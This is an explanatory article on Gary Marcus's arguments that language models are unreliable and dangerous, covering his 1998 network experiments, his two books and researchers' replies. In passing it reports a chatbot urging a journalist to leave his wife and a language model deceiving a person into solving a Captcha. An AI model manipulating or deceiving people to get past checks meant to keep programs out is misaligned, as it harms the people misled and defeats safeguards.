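# Gary Marcus on AI: doubts about its abilities and warnings about its harms in "Rebooting AI" and "Taming Silicon Valley"

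## Marcus, the two books and the terms they use

Gary Marcus (born 1970) is an American cognitive scientist, professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University (NYU), and one of the best-known public critics of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry. He has made his case to general readers in two books. *Rebooting AI* (2019), which he wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, argues that the methods then dominant in the field cannot by themselves produce machines that understand the world. *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) argues that technology companies have rushed an unreliable product to the public, that the damage could extend to democracy and public safety, and that only firm regulation will contain it. Marcus still believes both that AI is much weaker than its makers claim and that it is dangerous enough to need strict laws.

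### Career

Marcus writes in *Taming Silicon Valley* that he learned to program at eight and at fifteen wrote a Latin-to-English translator on a Commodore 64, an early home computer. The translator helped him get into college two years early. He studied cognitive science, the study of how minds work, at Hampshire College in Massachusetts, and earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1993 under the psychologist Steven Pinker.

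Marcus's doctoral research was about a mistake that small children make. A child who already says "went" will sometimes say "goed", a word that no adult taught them. Marcus and Pinker argued that the child has learned a rule, "add -ed", and uses it whenever they can't remember the irregular form. Rival researchers argued that no rule was necessary, because a neural network, a program that adjusts the strengths of many simple connections as it processes examples, could make the same errors by analogy with verbs like "walked" and "showed". The English past tense became a test of whether the mind uses rules, and Marcus has been arguing about neural networks ever since.

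In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues reported in the journal *Science* that even seven-month-old infants pick up abstract patterns. The infants listened to made-up phrases with a fixed pattern, such as "ga ti ga", and then to phrases made entirely of new syllables. They paid more attention to the new phrases that broke the pattern. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) Marcus argued more generally that a mind needs symbols and rules as well as networks. He told Justin Hendrix, in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (2024), that the book also predicted the fabrications that chatbots later became notorious for.

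He has also worked in the AI industry. In his forties he started Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company, which Uber bought in December 2016. He directed Uber's AI work for a few months and left in March 2017. Two years later he founded Robust.AI, a robotics company, with Rodney Brooks, who had co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

Marcus writes that until early 2023 he thought companies such as Microsoft and Google were handling AI sensibly. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay less than a day after releasing it, because Tay was repeating Nazi slogans. In February 2023 the company's new chatbot, Sydney, urged a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife, but Microsoft made minor changes and kept it running. Marcus blames this change in what companies would tolerate on the sudden popularity of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November.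 That March he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and on 16 May he testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Marcus still comments regularly in the press. In PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), an interview from the day in September when technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI, he argued that companies cannot be left to police themselves. Six days later, he told Fox Business viewers that AI would lead to deaths, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

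### The vocabulary

The linguist Emily Bender (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence* that people use the term "artificial intelligence" for chess programs, face matching and predicting protein shapes as well as for chatbots, and she denies that it has ever referred to a coherent set of technologies. Marcus mostly criticizes one branch, *generative AI*, which produces text, images, sound or code from a prompt. The main kind is the *large language model* (LLM), the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

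An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its developers split an enormous body of writing into tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, the network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. If the passage is "the capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris", a probability of 0.8 for "Paris" gives a penalty of about 0.22, while a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program slightly adjusts the network's numerical settings to reduce the penalty, then moves on to the next passage. A large model has many billions of these settings. To write, the finished model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

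A bare text predictor makes a poor assistant, so companies train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. In recent years they have also rewarded it for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. No one writes the model's behaviour down as a list of rules at any stage. This is why Marcus (2024), in *Taming Silicon Valley*, calls generative AI a black box, meaning that engineers know how to build such a system but not what it will do at a given moment. One of his examples is Microsoft's Copilot, which occasionally answered a request for rhymes with "some" with a sentence about the sun peeking through the clouds.

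A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact. One system, for example, falsely stated that Marcus had a pet chicken named Henrietta. His explanation, in the interview with Hendrix, is that training breaks the source material into little pieces, and the model puts pieces together in statistically probable ways with no record of where each came from. The basic training rewards plausible English, and a sentence about a man and his chicken is plausible. Marcus also complained in 2024 that the systems could not look a claim up. Leading chatbots now search the web, which reduces hallucination but has not ended it.

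*Scaling* means improving models by increasing their size, data and computing power without changing the basic design. Its supporters argue from experience that as developers have increased all three together, prediction error has fallen fairly smoothly and models have gained new abilities. Marcus does not dispute that bigger models improved, but he doubts that further scaling will cure hallucination or poor reasoning, and he describes the promise that more data will fix both as selling hope.

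*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions differ, and a forecast of AGI means little without one. OpenAI's charter defines it as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which a system might conceivably do while still making occasional bizarre mistakes. Marcus cares a great deal about those mistakes. His standard in *Taming Silicon Valley* is the computer in *Star Trek*, which the crew could count on for a sound answer to a sensible question. He finds that LLMs lack *reliability*, meaning how consistently a system is right across the situations in which people use it, rather than how well it performs at its best.

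His preferred remedy is *neurosymbolic AI*, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, symbols or logical tools. For example, a network that has only seen examples of sums may go wrong on numbers longer than those it trained on, whereas a program that contains the rule for carrying digits works at any length. But that rule doesn't help with recognizing a face or following a rambling question, which networks do very well. Jewell notes in *Book Commentary* that Marcus thinks neither approach alone is enough to produce AGI. An LLM that uses a calculator for arithmetic is a limited example of the combination, and people disagree about how much of today's AI counts as neurosymbolic.

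### *Rebooting AI* (2019)

Pantheon published *Rebooting AI: Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* on 10 September 2019, and a Vintage paperback followed in August 2020, according to the speakers' agency Leigh Bureau. Davis, the co-author, is a professor of computer science at NYU's Courant Institute who specializes in commonsense reasoning, the everyday knowledge (a tipped cup spills, a person cannot be in two rooms) that people use without noticing. On the book's website, Marcus and Davis date their collaboration to 2012.

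OpenAI had announced GPT-2, an early predecessor of today's chatbots, only seven months before "Rebooting AI" was published. It could write plausible text for a few paragraphs, and hardly anyone outside the field had used it. The famous successes of the period were in games. Marcus and Davis's central claim, as their publisher, Penguin Random House, summarizes it, is that these victories came in closed systems with fixed rules and are little guide to how AI will perform in an open-ended world. A computer winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* does not mean that fully autonomous cars or superintelligent machines are close. The field was relying on statistics and ever larger collections of data, and they argue that the way forward is to take hints from the human mind and give machines common sense and deep understanding.

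The authors wrote for people with no technical training. Meverel, in a review of *Rebooting AI*, had in mind readers who smelled a rat in the press releases but lacked the knowledge to second-guess them. The table of contents, which the bookseller Fishpond reproduces, gives eight chapters and an epilogue:

- "Mind the Gap" and "What's at Stake" set expectations against reality and explain why the difference matters.
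- "Deep Learning, and Beyond" deals with the neural-network methods that dominated the field.
- "If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?" and "Where's Rosie?" take up language and household robots (Rosie is the robot maid in the cartoon *The Jetsons*).
- "Insights from the Human Mind" and "Common Sense, and the Path to Deep Understanding" contain the proposed remedy.
- "Trust" asks what it would take to depend on such machines.

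In 2019 Marcus was mainly trying to change the direction of AI research, and the page counts of "Rebooting AI" reflect this. The two chapters on the remedy fill 64 of roughly 200 pages, while "What's at Stake" is the shortest chapter, at fourteen. In its summary, the publisher even reassures readers that, if people are wise, they "won't need to worry about a future of machine overlords".

### *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024)

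MIT Press published *Taming Silicon Valley: How We Can Ensure That AI Works for Us* in September 2024, five years after *Rebooting AI*, as a paperback of about 240 pages. Marcus wrote it alone, after ChatGPT had come into wide use and after his Senate appearance. The tone differs from the earlier book's, and he addresses voters more than scientists. The description on Leigh Bureau's page for the book recommends it to "every concerned citizen" and compares it with Thomas Paine's *Common Sense*, the pamphlet that rallied American colonists to independence.

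*Taming Silicon Valley* starts from four problems: generative AI is deeply flawed, companies' talk of responsible AI does not match their conduct, the industry has wildly oversold what it can deliver, and power is becoming concentrated in a few firms. Part I, a "reality check", covers the technology and its dangers. Berkowitz (2024), in a reader's review, counts twelve risks there, from disinformation to environmental harm. Part II covers money and rhetoric, and how technology companies have, in Marcus's view, misled the public and the government. Part III makes eleven demands, though the publisher's description mentions only eight suggestions. DataEthics's list of the demands includes data rights, privacy, liability, independent oversight, a dedicated AI agency and international governance. The last demand is for research into "genuinely trustworthy AI". It returns to the argument of *Rebooting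 AI* (2019), since Marcus thinks the best hope may be an entirely different technical approach. An epilogue tells readers how they can help.

Reviewers mostly welcomed *Taming Silicon Valley*. Kirkus Reviews gave it a star but found some proposals "more hopeful than realistic", and Publishers Weekly judged it "shrewd and levelheaded". Michael Rosen disagreed in his Washington Free Beacon review, *AI in the Crosshairs*, calling the book's claims one-sided and its account of the harms overstated.

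### Overhyped and dangerous

Marcus titled the introduction to *Taming Silicon Valley* "If We Don't Change Course, We Will Lose Society As We Know It". Within a few pages he writes that generative AI is "wildly overhyped" and that its tangible contributions so far have been limited. He also writes that, in the worst case, "unreliable and unsafe AI" could lead to mass catastrophes, such as chaos in electrical grids, accidental war or "fleets of robots run amok". He asks whether AI will kill us or save us, and answers that nobody knows.

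Marcus also combines doubts about AI's abilities with warnings about its harms outside the two books. In *'We Have to Get It Right'*, a podcast note from the Center for Humane Technology, Harris and Raskin place him among those who think the technology is about to hit a wall, and report his view that society is badly unprepared for its risks however fast it progresses. According to Haberler's *New York Üniversitesi profesörü Gary Marcus, 2027'de AGI'ye ulaşılamayacağını söyledi* (2026), a Turkish news report, he told a technology summit in Dubai in December 2026 that AGI would not arrive in 2027. He also called for global regulation on the model of the FDA, the US agency that approves new drugs.

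Some readers think Marcus's doubts about AI's abilities contradict his warnings about its harms, because a technology too weak to do what its makers promise should also be too weak to bring down a society. Others see no conflict, because a system's mistakes can do great harm if enough people rely on it, and because forgers and propagandists don't need a machine that understands what it writes.

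## Why Marcus thinks language models are unreliable and far from general intelligence

Marcus's case against today's language models began with a much smaller network, which he trained in the 1990s to copy binary numbers. It copied even numbers and got every odd one wrong. He has argued ever since that neural networks, including those in image classifiers, robots and now chatbots, do well on cases that resemble their training examples and fail on others that people find just as easy. Nobody disputes the original result, but researchers disagree about how much of it applies to LLMs.

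### The network that could not copy odd numbers

In the 1990s many psychologists modeled the mind with neural networks, and some hoped that these models would make mental rules unnecessary. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, tested that hope with one of the simplest rules, the identity function f(x) = x, whose output equals its input.

His network had ten input units (one for each digit of a binary number), ten hidden units, and ten output units. When he trained it on all 1,024 possible inputs, it mastered the task. He then started again and trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, so the last input was always 0. Given a row of 1s, this network returned the same row with the last digit changed to 0. It still failed on odd numbers when Marcus varied the learning rate, the number of hidden units and layers, and the order of the examples.

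Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, gives a four-digit version:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1010 | 1010 |
| Training | 0100 | 0100 |
| Training | 1110 | 1110 |
| Training | 0000 | 0000 |
| Test, people's answer | 1111 | 1111 |
| Test, network's usual answer | 1111 | 1110 |

The mistake follows from the way such a network learns. Backpropagation, the standard training method, adjusts the weight of each connection after each example, and the size of the adjustment is

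change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activity of the sending unit.

For an output unit, the error signal is (target − output) × output × (1 − output). In a simplified network without hidden units, if the input is 1010 and the first output unit gives 0.6 instead of 1, its error signal is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight from the first input digit, which is 1, rises by 0.5 × 0.096 × 1 = 0.048. The weight from the last input digit, which is 0, changes by 0.5 × 0.096 × 0 = 0. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so after a million even numbers that weight still has its random starting value.

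The last output unit has a target of 0 in every training example, so training lowers its other weights until it outputs roughly 0 whatever the first three digits are. When the network is given 1111, the only new signal comes through a connection that training never changed. The last output therefore stays at 0, and the network returns 1110 (fourteen) instead of 1111 (fifteen).

A person would apply what they learned from the first three columns to the fourth. The network can't, because the equation for each output unit contains that unit's own error and nothing about the other outputs. Extra hidden units don't help, since the last output unit must still learn its own response to them.

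Marcus also tested whether broader training would help the network. He first trained it to copy all the numbers, including odd ones, so that it was familiar with the last digit. He then taught it to reverse strings of digits using only even numbers, and it did not extend reversal to the odd numbers. In another test, he trained a network that reads one word at a time on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", and then gave it "a blicket is a". People complete this with "blicket", but the network sometimes activated "rose" or "tulip" and sometimes activated no word strongly.

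Marcus did not fault the network's logic. A final 1 never appears in the training data, so 1110 is a sound induction, though people make a different one.

### Variables and the training space

Marcus calls the region covered by the training examples the *training space*. An input lies inside it if each of its features appeared somewhere in training, even in a different combination. In the four-digit example, 0110 is inside, although the network never saw it, and 1111 is outside. A network can fill in gaps within the space (interpolation), but the networks he tested could not go beyond it (extrapolation). He uses *generalization outside the training range* to mean getting cases right that differ in kind from the training examples.

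The boundary doesn't matter for a rule. A computer's copy instruction works on strings the machine has never processed, because it is defined over a variable, a placeholder that can take any value. Marcus infers that human minds contain something similar. A speaker who has just made up the verb "outgorbachev" can immediately produce "outgorbacheving". Rules like this give each new input its own new output, so the speaker can't produce the form just by assigning the verb to a familiar category. Marcus also cites his 1999 study of seven-month-old infants as evidence, because every syllable in the test phrases had not appeared earlier in the experiment.

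Marcus made some qualifications that later summaries tend to omit. He accepts that networks can contain rules. For example, a network can copy any whole number if a single input unit represents the number and a connection of weight 1 joins it to a single output unit. But he considers this network just a copy instruction built from neural parts. He also accepts that people sometimes fail to extrapolate. In one study, researchers secretly distorted the feedback people received as they pointed at targets, and the adjustment people learned weakened with distance from the trained spots.

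The first qualification makes his theory of the mind hard to refute, since he can reclassify any network that passes his tests as a rule system. His claim about learning is easier to test. Marcus held that backpropagation can detect correlations between features but never between variables, so a learner must have machinery for symbols from the start. If ordinary training can produce that machinery, this claim is wrong.

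### How network researchers answered

Jeff Elman, a cognitive scientist in San Diego who had designed the word-by-word network, replied the same year. In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, he argued that the odd-number failure was a natural failure of perception. Kittens that grow up without seeing horizontal stripes do not develop the brain cells that respond to them, he noted, but nobody concludes that cats lack some power of reasoning. The infants in the laboratory had already been listening for months, so the "new" syllables were made of familiar sounds. This is a fair point about the infants, but it accounts less well for Marcus's reversal test, which the network failed even though the last digit was familiar.

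Elman thought it more interesting to ask whether a network can use a known word in a new position. He generated 1,000 sentences in which "boy" appeared as a subject but never as an object. After 5,000 training steps, the network still followed the raw statistics and gave "boy" little weight after "the girl talks to". After 10,000, it predicted "boy" there, because "boy" had otherwise appeared in the same contexts as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob". Marcus replied that Elman had changed the subject. Many nouns can follow "the girl talks to", so the network only had to put "boy" in the class of people, whereas "a blicket is a" has one right ending, "blicket". Each man was right about his own test, and language requires both abilities.

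Twenty years later, when Marcus brought the experiment back, many readers ridiculed it. Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, found the task "surprisingly easy to solve". A plain single-layer network failed on the odd numbers, with an average squared error of 0.99, but four small changes each brought the error below 0.0001. One was to write the digit 1 as the number 0 and the digit 0 as the number 1. The last input is then always 1 for even numbers, so training adjusts its connection. Another was convolution, which slides the same weights along all the digits, so what the network learns about copying the first digit also applies to the last.

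Mitchell and colleagues called the recoding trick a cheap hack and did not conclude that Marcus was wrong. They think the underlying problem runs through most of machine learning. To show this, they tested a model that judged whether one sentence contradicts another. It recognized 86% of the contradictions in a test set, but 78% when they swapped the two sentences in each pair, which changes nothing for a person. A version with the symmetry built in scored about 85% in both orders. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) treats the same kind of rule and also traces success or failure to how the designer encodes the inputs and trains the learner. In each case, a person who already knew the rule chose a design that suited it, which is close to what Marcus had been saying.

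### What carries over to transformers

LLMs are built on a different kind of network, the transformer. Marcus's network gave every digit its own unit and its own weights. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, uses the same weights at every position, and can carry information from one place in the text to another through an operation called attention. It can therefore easily complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket". The argument from the weight equations would still apply to a token that never occurred in training, but nearly every token in an LLM's vocabulary appears many times in its training data.

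Researchers have since looked inside a large model while it solved almost the same problem that Marcus had set the infants. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B, a model whose internal workings anyone can inspect, two short sequences that followed the pattern ABA or ABB and asked it to complete a third. They drew the tokens at random, so no knowledge of which words go together could help. The model got 95% right, and the work went through three stages:

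- Early in the network, some attention units compared the tokens within each example and marked each one by its role, A or B, whatever the token was.
- In the middle layers, others predicted which role should come next.
- Late in the network, a third group looked up the token that filled that role in the unfinished example.

To check that the roles were real, the researchers built pairs of prompts in which the same token played A in one and B in the other. When they copied internal activity from one prompt into the other, the model's answer shifted towards the one that the first prompt's pattern called for. This closely resembles applying a rule to a variable, although nobody programmed the model to do it.

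Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, then asked where such machinery comes from. They trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns and measured how often they could switch a network's answer by swapping its internal code for A with its code for B. The swap never worked with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, worked 5% of the time with 100, and worked nearly always with 500 or more. Training on a greater variety of rules had a similar effect. With 100 tokens, going from two rules to ten raised the success rate from 5% to 95%.

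The researchers also ran a version closer to Marcus's own test. During training, some tokens appeared only in role A and others only in role B, and then the roles were reversed. Networks with a small vocabulary failed because they had learned which token goes where, while networks with a large vocabulary passed. Most surprisingly, a plain multilayer network with no attention, a descendant of the kind Marcus used in 1998, did as well as the transformer. That counts heavily against his claim that a learner needs symbolic machinery from the start. But these were small networks on artificial tasks, and every token in the reversed test had appeared in training, though in the other role.

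Some researchers whose evidence Marcus once cited have also changed their views. In 2018 he relied on an experiment in which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that networks failed badly at recombining familiar parts. Lake is now a co-author of *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025), which argues that modern networks combine ideas and produce novel sentences well enough to undermine the old argument that only a symbolic mind could. The paper also lists remaining weaknesses. A misspelling or a change of capitalization can alter a model's behaviour unexpectedly, and hallucinations show that models handle meaning less robustly than they produce new sentences. LLMs also learn from trillions of words, whereas a child needs roughly 10 million to 100 million.

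So a weaker form of the 1998 argument still holds. Networks can learn rules, but whether they do depends on how varied their training was, and a user cannot easily tell where it was not varied enough. Marcus can still object to this, because he judges systems by their reliability.

### The argument of *Rebooting AI*

Marcus and Davis open *Rebooting AI* with three reasons people misjudge machines. The first is gullibility. People evolved among other people, and they readily assume that anything that talks has a mind. In the 1960s, some users confided in ELIZA, a program that turned their own phrases back into questions. The second is that people mistake success on an easy problem for progress on a hard one. The third is that when a system works some of the time, people assume a little more effort will make it work all the time. The book's recurring example is self-driving cars, since being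 able to drive on a clear day in light traffic is very far from being able to drive anywhere.

The second chapter covers the dangers of trusting such systems. The third covers deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, which Marcus and Davis call greedy, opaque and brittle. Marcus (2018) had made the technical case a year earlier in *Deep Learning*, which lists ten weaknesses and describes many of them as extensions of the odd-number problem. To illustrate the greed for data, he invents the word "schmister", meaning a sister over the age of 10 and under 21. A reader can use the word at once, whereas the network that made deep learning famous in 2012 needed about a million images to learn a thousand categories. As examples of brittleness, he reports that a system that played the video game Breakout very well failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height, and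 that another system captioned a parking sign covered in stickers as a well-stocked refrigerator.

#### Reading

The chapter on reading responds to headlines from January 2018, when systems from Microsoft and Alibaba matched people's scores on SQuAD, a test in which a system marks the words in a passage that answer a question. Marcus had already described how Robin Jia and Percy Liang lowered such scores by adding a single irrelevant sentence to the passage. One system correctly named John Elway as a Super Bowl quarterback, but switched to "Jeff Dean" when they added a made-up sentence about a quarterback of that name in another game. Across sixteen systems, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

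Marcus and Davis object that even without tricks, the test rewards the wrong skill, because most of what a reader understands is not stated in the text. In one of their examples, two children, Chloe and Alexander, go for a walk. Alexander sees a cat and points it out to Chloe, who goes to pet it. A system can find who went for a walk by matching words. Every reader also knows that Chloe saw the cat, although the text never says so.

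Marcus and Davis give a longer example from Laura Ingalls Wilder's children's book *Farmer Boy*. Almanzo finds a wallet in the street and asks a Mr Thompson whether he has lost one. Thompson slaps his hand to his pocket and shouts that he has, with fifteen hundred dollars in it. A reader understands that Thompson didn't know about the loss until Almanzo spoke, that he slapped his pocket to check, and that he is alarmed because the sum is large. To understand this, the reader has to keep track of what each person knows and when. Current chatbots routinely answer questions about passages like this, so it no longer works as a test, but it still shows what Marcus and Davis mean by understanding.

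#### Robots

Rosie, the robot maid of the next chapter, would need to work out where she is, what is going on around her, what to do right now, how to do it, and what to plan over the longer term. Robotics had made good progress on finding a robot's position and controlling its limbs. Marcus and Davis see the other three as the problem, above all understanding the situation. A robot vacuum cleaner doesn't need that understanding because it only has to cover the floor and turn when it bumps into something. A robot clearing a dinner table has to tell leftovers from rubbish and notice a child reaching for the knife, and its training data can't include every kitchen.

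#### Common sense and trust

The next two chapters present the positive proposal, starting with eleven clues that Marcus and Davis take from psychology about how human thought works. These include that people use internal representations, build complex thoughts from simpler ones, and keep track of individual people and things, and that infants are not blank slates. Marcus and Davis then turn to common sense, which they think begins with time, space and cause. People know that an object stays where they left it unless something moves it, that two things can't fill the same place at once, and that some events cause others. They can use this knowledge to work out a great deal that nobody has told them. For example, someone who looks at a cheese grater can see why the holes have sharp edges and where the cheese will go. Marcus quotes an earlier survey in which he and Davis asked whether you can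 make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin.

In the last chapter, "Trust", Marcus and Davis argue that AI should be engineered like bridges and lifts, with a margin of safety, plans for parts to fail and tests under stress. They doubt that anyone can do this for a system whose behaviour nobody can break down into parts and check.

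### The remedy: networks joined to knowledge

Marcus has never proposed abandoning neural networks. He calls deep learning a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers and pliers. He concedes that symbolic programs have often been brittle on their own, and he suggests combining the two approaches, much as the brain seems to combine different kinds of processing. In 2018 he could point only to "tentative steps" toward this, including neurosymbolic modelling and networks with an external memory.

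Two years later, in *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) set out a fuller plan for building "robust" intelligence, which need not be superhuman but must apply what it knows as dependably as an ordinary adult does. The plan has four parts: a hybrid architecture, a large store of knowledge (some of it abstract and causal), the ability to reason over that knowledge, and *cognitive models*, by which he means internal records of the things in a situation, their properties and how they change. A video game, for example, keeps a record of a character's location, health and possessions, and updates it after each move.

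Marcus complained that GPT-2, the transformer of the day, kept no record of a situation that it could update as events changed it. He gave it the start of a story in which six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-2 wrote that there were now seventeen frogs. When he wrote that someone had dropped clothes off at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, it said the clothes were at "my mom's house". In both cases GPT-2 gave the right kind of answer, a number or a place, but the wrong number or place. A program with a cognitive model would set the count to 6, subtract 2, add 3 and report 7. It would store "dry cleaner's" as the location of the clothes until some event changed it.

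Marcus coined the term "pointillistic" for intelligence like GPT-2's, which gets many cases right but fails unpredictably on others that look similar. He did not expect more data or better networks, including transformers, to fix this. In *The Next Decade in AI*, he argues that AI systems without detailed internal models of the world "will forever resemble GPT-2".

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), took the opposing view in his essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued from seventy years of AI research that methods that exploit growing computing power far outperform methods that build in human knowledge. Marcus replied that Sutton's successes came from closed domains such as games and speech recognition, while common sense is open-ended. This distinction is real, but the reply committed Marcus to predicting that scale alone would keep failing at ordinary conversation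 and everyday reasoning. Within a few years, language models no longer made GPT-2's particular mistakes with frogs and laundry. Marcus's plan was also a research programme, with no working system that anyone could compare with the networks.

### What *Taming Silicon Valley* adds

By 2024 Marcus was writing about systems that hundreds of millions of people used, and hallucination had become his main example of their unreliability. He calls LLMs "autocomplete on steroids" and attributes their hallucinations to training, which breaks source text into fragments. When a model recombines these fragments, the result is usually true, because most things that sound plausible are true, but nothing in the basic mechanism distinguishes true results from false ones.

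Marcus has often used the example of a model that falsely reported that Elon Musk had died in a car crash in 2018. Plenty of text connects Musk with Tesla, Tesla with crashes, and crashes with deaths. A text predictor has only these connections, so it can't look up whether Musk is alive, as a program that kept a record for each person could.

Marcus traces this back to his early work on whether a network can keep individuals apart. In one of his examples, a network represents Arthur by switching on units 1 and 2, Victoria by units 3 and 4, Penny by 1 and 3, and Mike by 2 and 4. To represent Arthur and Victoria together, it switches on all four units, which is also the pattern for Penny and Mike, so the pattern doesn't record which features belong to whom. In *The Algebraic Mind*, he used his aunt Esther as an example, arguing that a network that learned she had won the lottery would tend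 to infer that similar people had won it too.

The illustration is out of date for text in a model's input. In a second experiment, Li and Webb trained networks on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". The networks learned to attach the same internal label to a name and its attribute, so they did not mix up Alice and Bob. Marcus's account better fits what a model learned in training, from millions of documents it can no longer access. This would also explain why letting chatbots search the web has reduced hallucination, since searching adds the relevant text to their input.

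The book's example about reasoning is based on an old riddle that asks whether a pound of bricks or a pound of feathers weighs more. They weigh the same. When someone changed the amounts, for example to one pound of bricks and two pounds of feathers, a chatbot still answered that they weighed the same. The original riddle was so common in its training text that the chatbot gave the usual answer despite the different numbers. Marcus takes this as a sign that the system had matched the wording without working out the weights.

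Companies fix errors like this once they become famous, but Marcus claims that the fixes don't generalize. The chatbot gets the published question right, and someone soon finds another question, or another wording, that exposes the same weakness. Marcus observed this problem on a small scale in 1998. One could train the word-by-word network on "an X is an X" for 999 different words, and it would still fail on the thousandth. If correcting an LLM works the same way, each patch adds one more case to the training space, and there will always be new cases. On this view, the systems can improve for years without becoming dependable, and Marcus thinks this keeps them far from general intelligence.

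Li and Webb offer evidence for another possibility, that with enough variety a network stops collecting cases and learns the rule. Their networks with the smallest vocabulary made that change only long after they had passed 95% accuracy on the ordinary test, so a high score on that test did not show whether a network had learned the rule.

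## Why Marcus thinks weak AI is dangerous

Marcus believes that each fix to a chatbot only adds one more case it can handle, so it can answer nearly everything a person asks and still fail on the next question. He thinks this makes it more dangerous than a plainly bad program. People would soon stop trusting a program that was wrong half the time, but they get out of the habit of checking one that is nearly always right, and nothing warns them when to start again. In the introduction to *Taming Silicon Valley*, Marcus writes that generative AI is right often enough "to lull us into complacency, even as mistakes invariably slip through".

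Marcus sees no contradiction in calling AI systems both weak and dangerous. He expects accidents because people rely on the systems too much. He also expects *misuse*, the deliberate use of AI to do harm, because AI makes lying and stealing easier. People who misuse AI can tolerate its mistakes. A fraudster who sends out thousands of messages needs only a few replies, and a propagandist doesn't care whether a story is true.

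### Mediocre AI, widely deployed

Marcus stated this view most clearly in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* in March 2023, a day before the open letter calling for a pause in AI training became public. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had just told CBS that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. When Marcus repeated the warning on Twitter, people who knew him as a sceptic asked whether he had changed his mind. One colleague worried that the letter would cause unjustified fears of imminent AGI.

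Marcus replied that his beliefs had not changed. Like Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, he still thought LLMs were an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, and he did not expect machines to start rapidly improving themselves soon. He complained that much of the writing on AI risk dealt only with machines smarter than people. He called the near-term danger "MAI risk", where MAI stands for mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely deployed. By wide deployment he meant both how many people use the software and how much access it has to the rest of the world.

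Marcus writes that the critical variable is "not intelligence but power", and that power often comes down to access. An idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. By the same reasoning, a company that lets a language model send emails or make payments makes its mistakes more dangerous without making it more intelligent. Marcus's example was Adept.AI, a start-up that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any piece of software, even though the models still hallucinated.

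On misuse, he cited a report published that week by Europol, the European Union's police agency. Europol expected LLMs to help fraudsters write more convincing messages, faster and in greater numbers, and to imitate a particular person's writing style. Marcus also mentioned OpenAI's finding that a language model had tricked someone into solving a Captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. This example fits his label poorly, because the danger came from something the model did well.

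Marcus also made a much bigger claim, that terrorists using LLMs, perhaps together with mass propaganda, could set off a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than Covid-19. He gave no evidence for how LLMs would lead to either outcome, and he admitted that nobody knew how likely any of this was. The 1% figure in his tweet was only a thought experiment. His argument about the risk of accidents and fraud is much stronger because it depends only on things LLMs could already do.

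Dan Brickley, a researcher at Google, asked where AI ranked among the world's dangers. Marcus called the ranking a red herring. Sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, he wrote, and car accidents kill fewer than either, but nobody concludes that doctors should ignore sepsis or that governments should repeal seat-belt laws. This is a good answer to someone who wants to do nothing about AI, but it doesn't help a government decide how much money and attention to take from other problems and spend on AI.

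### An illustration with invented numbers

Marcus's argument about accidents comes down to a multiplication:

errors acted on = number of uses × error rate × share of wrong answers that people act on without checking.

The two columns below describe an imaginary chatbot, first as a new product and then a few years later. All the numbers are made up.

| | New product | A few years later |
|---|---|---|
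| Uses | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Error rate | 5% | 1% |
| Wrong answers | 500,000 | 10 million |
| Share acted on unchecked | 20% | 40% |
| Errors acted on | 100,000 | 4 million |
| Errors acted on, per use | 1 in 100 | 1 in 250 |

The chatbot is now five times more accurate, but people act on forty times as many of its errors. Each use is safer, so a customer can truthfully say the product has improved, even though society has more mistakes to deal with.

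Most of the increase comes from the growth in use. If people had still acted on only 20% of the wrong answers, the total would have reached 2 million. If use had stayed at 10 million, people would have acted on 100,000 errors even if they checked nothing, the same number as at the start. So with these numbers, complacency can cancel out the gain in accuracy, but the total can't rise above where it started unless use also grows.

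The example shows that total harm can grow even as accuracy improves, but not that it has grown. It also leaves out the 990 million correct answers, and the mistakes that people would have made with a search engine or a guess. Cars can likewise become safer while total crashes rise because people drive more. Governments responded to crashes with seat belts and speed limits rather than a ban on driving, and Marcus wants roughly the same approach for AI. But wrong answers are harder to notice than car crashes, because someone who acts on one may never find out it was wrong.

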